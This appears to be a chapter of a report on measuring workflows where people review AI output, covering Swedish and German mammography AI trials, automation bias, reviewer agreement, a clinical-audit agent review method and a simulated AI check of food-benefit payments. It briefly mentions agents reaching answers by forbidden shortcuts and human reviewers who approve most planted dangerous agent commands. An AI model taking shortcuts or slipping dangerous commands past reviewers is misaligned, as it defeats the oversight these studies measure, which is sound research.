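In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or more, they read the images once without help and then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

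The table uses the trial's interim analysis. It leaves out 306 mammograms in the AI group that the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Of the cancers that radiologists found, 85% were in the 7% of mammograms with the highest scores. This suggests that the software chose the right mammograms for a second reading, but it doesn't show how many cancers a second reader would have found in the others. The researchers had to wait for the missed cancers to appear to learn that.

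### Cancers found and cancers missed

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

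| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, this saved nearly 1,000 hours.

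The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI workflow than with double reading, with a 95% range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The whole range is below that limit, so the trial showed what statisticians call non-inferiority. But the range also includes no difference. Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of detecting it.

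The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it mostly reflects extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93) = 78.4%.

Since the two groups were almost the same size, they probably had about the same number of cancers at the start. But radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, and only 11 fewer appeared afterward. Some of the other extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that double reading would have found at a later screening. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

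Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without. However, Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If the AI workflow mainly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in that group in the next round.

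### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

A larger German study, PRAIM, shows why random assignment matters. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) analyzed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose, case by case, whether to use AI software from the company Vara. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

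The software tagged mammograms that it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked.

Radiologists could see which mammograms were tagged normal in their list of cases before they chose which program to use. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining difficult cases. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms than the AI group. Across both groups, radiologists found about 14 cancers per 1,000 untagged mammograms and fewer than 0.2 per 1,000 tagged ones. This imbalance alone would have made the AI group's detection rate about 13% lower.

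The researchers learned of the habit during data collection and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the cases so that the two groups had a similar mix of AI tags and radiologists.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
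| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the benefit for detection and turns a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The reversal must come mainly from adjusting for who read the mammograms, presumably because the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women. The AI tags can't explain it, because the recall rate was higher in the AI group among untagged mammograms (92 women per 1,000, compared with 70 in the control group) and slightly higher among tagged ones too.

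This correction may be right, but it works only if the researchers accounted for every important difference between the groups. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI use, the difference shrank to 0.8%, as it should. But the 95% range ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check can't rule out a bias of several percent. Some of the researchers were Vara staff. Random assignment makes such corrections much less important, because only chance can make the groups differ at the start.

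PRAIM shows more than MASAI about how the AI helped. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. They also found 20 cancers in the AI group among mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues have not yet reported interval cancers, so their results don't include the cancers that radiologists missed.

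### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists may get better results overall with AI and still fail to recognize its bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists can recognize bad advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, giving 27 of them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong, much like the seeded faults in the test of Claude Code's permission prompts.

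The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Average if 30% are wrong | Average if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

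The researchers acknowledged the lack of readings without AI suggestions as a limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Without such readings, the experiment can't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than none. A later experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had a similar result. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers.

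A team can improve on average despite this weakness if the advice is usually right. If *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong,

average accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy with right suggestions + *w* × accuracy with wrong suggestions

Suppose an inexperienced radiologist chooses the correct category 70% of the time without help. With suggestions that are wrong 10% of the time, average accuracy rises to 0.9 × 79.7% + 0.1 × 19.8% = 74%. The radiologist does better overall but much worse when the AI is wrong. The suggestions would help on average if fewer than about 16% were wrong. This assumes that wrong suggestions are no harder to catch when they are rare.

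MASAI's designers wanted the AI to influence the radiologists. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make them less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. In signal detection terms, the score was meant to shift each radiologist's threshold in the right direction. But when a woman with cancer gets a low score, the radiologist becomes less likely to recall her, and only one radiologist reads her mammogram. In earlier studies of the same software version, about 55% of interval cancers had scores below 10.

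Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not risen. But that rate measures only needless recalls. If radiologists trust low AI scores too much, the cancers they miss appear later as interval cancers, and the final results make a large increase in those unlikely. The researchers also warn that radiologists may rely more on AI over time, which a trial of a newly introduced system could fail to detect.

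### Agreement between two readers

A screening program can measure how often its readers agree without waiting two years for missed cancers to appear. Researchers often call this agreement "inter-rater reliability", which is different from reliability in the sense of the probability that a system performs its required function.

Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 scans.

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader clears | Total |
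|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First reader clears | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 of the scans, or 96%. But each clears 96% of the scans, so they would agree on most of them even if they made their decisions independently. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. Two independent readers who each recall 4% of scans would both recall 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% and both clear 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so *e* is 92.32%. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

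Kappa depends on how often the readers recall women as well as how often they agree. If both readers had recalled the same 480 scans, both had cleared another 480, and each had recalled 20 that the other cleared, they would still have agreed on 96% of scans. But chance agreement would have been only 50%, so kappa would have been 0.92. Kappas from a screening program and a clinic for women with symptoms are therefore hard to compare.

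Neither figure measures whether the radiologists are right. Suppose eight of the 1,000 women have cancer. The pair has found every cancer if all eight are among the 20 women both radiologists recalled, and none if all eight are among the 940 both cleared. Agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.48 in both cases. Two radiologists can also agree because they followed the same wrong suggestion from an AI system.

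Very high agreement can mean that a second reader adds little. A second radiologist who always repeated the first one's decision would produce a kappa of 1 and find no extra cancers. In MASAI, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden, so a high kappa might partly reflect the second reader deferring to the first. In the German program, the two radiologists make their initial readings independently.

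### Whether the team beats its better member

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the combination was better than the software alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this harder comparison by combining the results of many experiments. It covered 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library, a website that reposts research abstracts.

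On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, the combinations often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. They were also more likely to succeed when people working alone were better than the AI.

This is consistent with MASAI, because a team can do better than its people alone and still do worse than its software alone, as Team A did in the override example. The average also covers many different tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular workflow.

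Later evidence on AI for medical images has been more favorable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has been tested in randomized trials. These trials mostly test whether AI improves on current practice, which is the easier question.

Software alone may be a hard standard to beat in breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's, probably in part because the researchers followed women for 39 months and so counted more late-appearing cancers as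 misses. The comparison is with one radiologist, and a second reader would normally find some of the cancers the first missed.

### The benefits and costs of a trial

MASAI's main advantage as a measurement is that it doesn't require assuming that errors are independent. Two radiologists may overlook the same faint cancer, or a low AI score may make a radiologist less careful, but the final counts already include both effects.

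But the trial took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the interval-cancer results in January 2026, and the software changed in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared MASAI's version of Transpara, 1.7, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them. This will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

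A trial also covers a limited set of operating conditions, and an AI system may need adjusting for others. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast-imaging specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. When researchers ran Google's system on new cases at 12 British sites, they had to reset its threshold because the data differed from the earlier mammograms.

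MASAI also provides little evidence about why more cancers were found. The trial changed the number of readers, showed radiologists a risk score, marked suspicious areas and told radiologists to recall most women with the very highest scores, and any of these changes could explain the increase. A hospital that wanted to keep the scores but remove the marks could not tell from the trial whether it would get the same result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in one part of the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI acted as a third reader and the radiologists could not see its results. This prevents the AI from influencing their first judgments, but it doesn't reduce the number of mammograms they read.

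An invoice company could run such a trial much faster. Suppose 3% of its invoices are still wrong after the clerk's review, and it hopes a new workflow will reduce this to 2.4%. It would need about 23,000 invoices, split at random between the current and new workflows, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 2,000 invoices a day, the trial would take 12 working days. But wrong payments can go unnoticed unless someone checks, so somebody would have to establish the correct answer for all 23,000 invoices.

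## A clinical-audit agent, benefit payments, and calculating machine and reviewer together

A randomized trial measures how well a machine and its reviewers work together, but only in the arrangement it tests. A company that wants to compare many arrangements or decide how many reviewers to hire usually has to calculate the answer. Researchers made two such calculations in late 2026. One was of how many of an agent's answers a person must check for the whole workflow to reach a set reliability. The other was of whether AI could find enough mistakes in food-benefit payments for US states to avoid a financial penalty. In both, the researchers assumed how well the reviewers would do.

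### An agent that audits patient records

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a method they developed at Scale AI. They tried it on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's records to answer a question about their care.

One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must find the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It then determines when the scan took place and checks whether creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times the usual level. It can answer yes or no, or say that the record lacks the necessary data or that the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

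READY first defines success. In the main analysis, an agent succeeds if its answer matches a reference answer, which can be that the record lacks the data. The researchers then ran 16 agents on 750 cases and randomly split the cases into two halves of 375, one for choosing a review rule and the other for testing it.

### Choosing which answers a person checks

The rule is a cutoff. If the agent's confidence is at or above it, the workflow accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews the case. Because the agent has already finished, moving the cutoff doesn't change its answers, and the researchers could try every cutoff on the same saved runs. For each one, they calculated

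reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those answers, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If a workflow accepts 70% of answers, of which 84% are right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, its reliability is 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 90% = 85.8%.

If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule sends the fewest cases to a person. A cutoff that only just reaches the target on one set of cases may do so partly by luck, so Chatrath and colleagues required an extra 5 percentage points. For a target of 76%, they chose the cutoff that required the least review among those that reached 81% on the first half. They tried 31 targets for each of the 16 agents, or 496 combinations. With the extra margin, 95% of the chosen rules passed the later test, compared with 46% without it.

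### Testing the rule on new cases

The researchers then froze each cutoff and applied it to the other 375 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, the workflow accepted 264 answers, of which 221 (83.7%) were right, and sent 111 to review. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the reliability of the whole workflow is 85.6%.

A company can't be sure that the agent would do as well on the next 264 answers. READY therefore replaces the 83.7% with a 95% lower confidence bound, which is about 79.5%. If the agent's true accuracy on accepted answers were that low, it would get 221 or more of 264 right only 5% of the time. The reliability to compare with the target is then

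0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% = 82.6%

This is above 76%, so the rule qualifies. GLM-5.2's rule had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review, the lowest share of any agent, so even a perfect reviewer could not have made it qualify.

Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified at 76%, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rule that sent every case to a person. It used only five different confidence values, so few cutoffs were possible, and every cutoff that accepted any cases accepted too many. Its "qualified" reliability of 90% is the figure assumed for the reviewers.

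The 76% target is low for a clinical audit, since it allows almost one final answer in four to be wrong.

### Two agents with similar accuracy

In the main result, Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate without review and GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate, on the half of the cases used to choose the rules. To qualify at 76%, Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2%.

The formula can be rewritten to show where such a difference comes from:

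reliability = agent's accuracy on all cases + share reviewed × (*h* − agent's accuracy on the reviewed cases)

Review helps most when it goes to cases that the agent got wrong. Suppose an agent is right 72.5% of the time, reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the workflow has to reach 81%. If the agent's confidence has nothing to do with whether it is right, its accuracy on the reviewed cases is also 72.5%. Review then raises a case's chance of being right by only 17.5 percentage points on average, and the company must review about 49% of cases. If an agent with the same accuracy is always less confident when it is wrong, every reviewed case is an error, and reviewing about 9% is enough.

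The table shows how the two real agents did on the test half. Some of its figures follow from the published percentages by arithmetic.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review | 282 of 375 (75.2%) | 260 of 375 (69.3%) |
| Cases reviewed | 111 (29.6%) | 147 (39.2%) |
| Wrong answers sent to review | 50 of 93 (54%) | 65 of 115 (57%) |
| Right answers sent to review | 61 of 282 (22%) | 82 of 260 (32%) |
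| Accuracy among accepted answers | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Reliability if reviewers are 90% right | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| Lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |

Each rule sent just over half of its agent's errors to review, but GPT-5.4's rule also sent many more correct answers than Sonnet 5's did. This fits the agents' AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

However, the two agents were less evenly matched than the headline figures suggest. Sonnet 5 was almost 6 percentage points more accurate on the test half and about 3 points more accurate over all 750 cases. Chatrath and colleagues had chosen the pair because they were nearly tied on the first half, and some of that tie was probably chance. The accuracy gap doesn't account for the difference in review, since the cutoffs came from the first half, where the agents were nearly tied. But part of Sonnet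 5's higher reliability on the test half comes from its higher accuracy there.

The size of the difference also depends on the target. At 71%, the two rules sent almost the same share to review, 12.0% for Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 failed the test. At 80%, the shares were 41.6% and 59.2%. A comparison at one target can even rank two models in the wrong order. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had identical accuracy on the first half, and Qwen's confidence separated right from wrong better, but at 76% Qwen's rule sent 61.9% to review and MiniMax's sent 33.9%. Qwen had no cutoff close to the target, so its rule overshot it by 11 points.

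### Stricter success and a simpler rule

An agent can reach the right answer by a forbidden shortcut. When Chatrath and colleagues counted such answers as failures, the average review rate across all agents and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the review rates of two of the Gemini agents rose from about 38% to 100%. The researchers write that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also became undeployable, but their results show both agents qualifying, with review rates of 41.6% and 46.9%. The gap between these two agents' review rates shrinks by almost half.

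The researchers also tried a rule that sent every "lacks the data" and "ambiguous" answer to a person, whatever the agent's confidence, and applied a cutoff only to yes and no answers. This needed slightly less review on average (48.9% compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time, because the agents were right only 49% of the time when they gave one of those two answers and 76% when they said yes or no. A company without useful confidence ratings could therefore start by sending its agent's least reliable kinds of answer to a person. It would have to keep measuring which kinds those are, since a new model might be good at them.

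### Reviewers who were never tested

No clinician reviewed any of the cases that the rules sent for review. Chatrath and colleagues state that the 90% is an assumption, and they repeated the procedure with other values.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Average share reviewed | Highest target reached with some answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | At least 85% |
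| 95% | 44.6% | At least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | At least 85% |

If reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases they have to review rises by 23 percentage points. No rule that leaves any cases to the agent can qualify at a target above 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations, the rule sends every case to a person, so the agent saves no reviewing.

Xue, Chatrath and Zhu report in *Introducing READY*, their announcement of the method, that reliability "tops out at the human reviewer's own accuracy". This is true of their main results but not in general. Reliability is an average of the agent's accuracy on accepted answers and the reviewers' accuracy on the others, so it can exceed the reviewers' accuracy when the agent is more accurate than they are on the answers it keeps. With reviewers at 90% accuracy, no agent was more accurate than they were on the answers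 it kept.

READY also calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen rule would still qualify. At the 76% target, that minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's result is therefore much less sensitive to the assumed reviewer accuracy, partly because fewer of its cases depend on a reviewer.

A company can convert these break-even figures into catch rates, which it can measure with seeded faults. Sonnet 5's rule sent 61 right answers and 50 wrong ones to review. If reviewers see the agent's answer and wrongly change 1% of the right ones, they must correct about 79% of the wrong ones to be right on 90% of the cases they review. To keep the rule above its break-even point, they need to correct only about 29%. For GPT-5.4, the two figures are 79% and 57%.

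The invoice clerk's 60% catch rate would be enough for both agents to reach the target, though only just for GPT-5.4. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that testers of Claude Code stopped, would leave both rules short of it. Auditing a record is very different from approving a command, so neither figure predicts how clinicians would do. After noticing a mistake, a reviewer of these audits also has to choose the right answer from the three others.

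Using a single accuracy figure for reviewers across all reviewed cases is a further simplification. The rule sends them the cases on which the agent was least confident, and many of these may be hard for people too. Clinicians who are right on 90% of ordinary audits could be right on a much smaller share of these. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may change with the cutoff, but their main calculation keeps it constant.

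### AI systems as the answer key

AI also mostly determined which answers counted as right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the 750 cases, reports that three AI systems produced the reference answers. They had the full rules for each question, including criteria that the tested agents didn't see. All three agreed on 556 cases, and two agreed on 183. Clinicians decided only the remaining 11 directly, although a clinical board wrote and approved the rules and checked a sample of the answers.

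Two of the three systems used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the 16 agents tested. If one of these models misreads a type of record in the same way in both roles, the mistake may count as a right answer, and a clinician who corrected it would then count as wrong. The assumed 90% is therefore how often reviewers would agree with this answer key.

The results also depend on the mix of cases. The benchmark has 25 kinds of question with 30 patients each. All the records came from one medical center, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult and incomplete ones. They warn that the mix doesn't show how common each answer is in practice, but *READY or Not* calls it the "natural cohort distribution". A hospital with more straightforward cases might need less review. The confidence bound also treats the 375 test cases as independent, so it is too generous if an agent's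 failures cluster on a few kinds of question.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the method. Its *Generative AI Evaluation for Enterprise* offers companies automated tests, human evaluation and monitoring of AI systems, so Scale AI benefits if customers conclude that ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough. The researchers published results that went against their expectations, such as those for the rule based on the kind of answer. But nobody has yet shown that a workflow qualified this way reaches its target with real reviewers.

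### Checking food-benefit payments

In the second calculation, people do the original work and AI looks for their mistakes. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State staff decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. A state's payment error rate is the money it overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits.

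From October 2027, a 2025 law will require states with an error rate of 6% or more to pay at least 5% of their benefit costs. A Senate committee has advanced a bill that would delay this. For some states, the charge could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An experienced reviewer can reduce errors by checking cases before the money goes out, but states don't have enough staff to check every case.

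*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared three ways of choosing what to check. The study used real errors that state auditors had found in sampled cases from fiscal year 2024, but it simulated the AI checks and the reviews.

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but doesn't show where it is. The reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of the case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting all the errors there.
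- **AI flags.** A language model reads the documents in every case and points to specific discrepancies. The reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the flagged errors that are real.
- **Both.** Reviewers check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then use ordinary checks on cases without flags.

An error has to pass through three stages for an AI flag to help. It must be detectable from the documents, the AI must flag it, and the reviewer must correct it. If a clerk mistypes the wages on a pay stub, the AI can compare the two figures. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, nothing in the documents shows it. For detectable errors, Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80%, so reviewers correct 80% × 80% = 64%. Multiplying is valid here because the second 80% applies only to errors that the AI has flagged. If *d* is the share of error dollars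 that are detectable,

remaining error rate ≈ starting error rate × (1 − 0.64*d*)

To get down to 6%, a state that starts at 9% needs *d* to be at least 52%, and one that starts at 12% needs at least 78%. If a state starts above about 16.7%, AI flags alone would not be enough even if every error were detectable.

The simulation's starting rates are probably too low because the public records leave out households that auditors found ineligible. The resulting error rates are generally a few percentage points below the official ones, so some states would need a larger reduction than the simulation suggests.

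### False flags and the cost of reviewing

For every 1,000 detectable errors in the simulation, the AI raises 800 true flags and 200 false ones, so 80% of flags point to real errors. Reviewers need about 83 hours to check all 1,000 flags and correct 640 errors, or just under eight minutes per corrected error. If only half of the flags pointed to real errors, the same 640 corrections would take about 133 hours.

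Chohlas-Wood didn't test other values for the share of flags that are real. The simulation also assumes that a false flag takes up time but never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment, so the false-change rate is zero. A real reviewer might change a correct benefit, or delay it by asking the household for more documents.

Combining AI flags with risk scores was usually much cheaper than using risk scores alone. In the 25 states (counting the District of Columbia) where both approaches got the error rate below 6%, the median cost of using risk scores alone was about seven times that of the combined approach. These costs cover reviewers' time but not building the systems or correcting the errors.

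Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour corrects an average of 7.7 errors. A reviewer who makes six ordinary checks an hour corrects at most three on average, even if every part of a case they check contains an error. A reviewer checking flags would still correct more errors per hour than this best case if at least about a third of the flags were real. But that comparison relies on the assumed review times and correction rates, which also need testing.

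### How many states reach the target

Twenty-seven states started with an error rate of 6% or more. The table shows how many of them get below 6% in the simulation when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | AI flags only | Risk scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 25 | 27 |
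| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% or 90% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

With AI flags alone, which kinds of error the AI can detect matters most. A better model might flag more of the detectable errors, but it couldn't find income that appears in none of the documents. AI flags quickly bring California below 6%, but Massachusetts runs out of detectable errors before it gets there and needs ordinary checks as well.

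Lowering the AI's flagging rate to 60% has the same effect as lowering the reviewers' correction rate to 60%, because both leave 48% of detectable errors corrected. The effects differ when states use both approaches. If the AI misses every error in a case, the case gets no true flag and may still receive an ordinary check. If a reviewer fails to correct a flagged error, the case gets no further check. The combined approach therefore reaches 25 states with weaker flagging and 24 with weaker reviewing.

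The same rule keeps the District of Columbia above 6% under the main assumptions, because it eliminates 55% of its error dollars and needs to eliminate about 57%. When reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 states get below 6%, but most have to spend more to do so.

Changing the time per review changes the costs but not the number of states that reach the target. Risk scores alone cost a median of 3.5 times as much as the combined approach if ordinary checks take five minutes, and 14 times as much if they take 20. Chohlas-Wood describes AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven and recommends comparing its flags with human assessments before a pilot. A state can use the simulation to plan such a pilot by working out what the AI and its reviewers would have to achieve, but the simulation is not evidence that they would achieve it.

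### Sending cases to the person who can help

Both calculations build on older research into when a machine should leave a decision to someone else. In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and declines the rest. When it answers fewer cases, its error rate on those cases usually falls. Chatrath and colleagues trace this idea to Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases, and their cutoff is an example of it.

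A low error rate among accepted answers doesn't show what happens to the answers that aren't accepted. Research on learning to defer addresses this by treating the person as part of the system. The machine learns when to answer and when to pass a case to the person, and the best choice depends on how well the person would handle that case.

Suppose the invoice company can review only one of two groups of invoices.

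| | Software right | Clerk right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint scans | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Unusual layouts | 75% | 97% | 22 points |

A confidence cutoff would send the faint scans to the clerk because the software does worst on them, but the clerk can hardly read them either. A system that had learned from the clerk's past decisions would send the unusual layouts instead.

READY counts the reviewer's results, as learning to defer does, but it assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Under that assumption, the agent's weakest cases are always the best ones to send to the reviewer, so the two approaches lead to the same choice. If the company had real figures for how well the reviewer handles each kind of case, it could apply the same formula to each kind separately and might choose a different rule.

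The SNAP simulation allows for one difference of this kind. Its risk scores find cases that are likely to be wrong, while its AI flags find errors that a reviewer can correct quickly. But it assumes reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors of every kind, whether the problem is a mistyped wage or a complicated household. To replace such assumptions, a state or hospital would have to record what its reviewers decide on each kind of case and check independently which were right.

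## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the measures are hard to combine

The clinical-audit study and the food-benefit simulation each produced a figure for a whole workflow, but only by assuming how well the reviewers would perform. The table compares them with the other main cases.

| Case | What counts as failure | Denominator | Who or what judges correctness | Severity counted? | Human reviewer |
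|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Sepsis without an alert, or an alert without sepsis | Hospital stays | A definition applied to patient records | No | Not measured |
| Customer-service agents | Wrong final state of the database | Runs of each task | A program, and an AI judge for safety | Only in separate safety scores | None |
| Order calls at clinics | A failed call to the records system | Calls | The records system | No | Not measured |
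| Model service | No valid response | Minutes or requests | Monitoring software | No | None |
| Approving an agent's commands | Approval of a dangerous command | Planted commands | The researchers who planted them | No | Measured |
| Child-welfare hotline | A decision that follows a wrong score | Calls | Recalculated scores | No | Measured |
| Self-driving tests | An exit from autonomous mode | Miles | Usually the driver | No | Affects the count, but not measured separately |
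| Breast screening | A missed cancer or a needless recall | Women screened | Later tests and diagnoses | Partly, by type and grade of cancer | Measured together with the AI |
| Clinical-audit agent | An answer that differs from the reference | Patient cases | Mostly other AI systems | No | Assumed |
| Food-benefit payments | Money overpaid or underpaid | Benefit dollars | State auditors | Yes, in dollars | Assumed |

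To calculate the reliability of a whole workflow, a company needs to know how often the AI system is wrong and how many of its real errors the reviewer catches. It also needs an independent check of the final results to test the calculation. None of these cases provides all three. The Swedish screening trial checked the final results but measured the radiologists and the software only in combination. Anthropic measured its reviewers with planted commands, which can't show how often Claude proposes a dangerous command.

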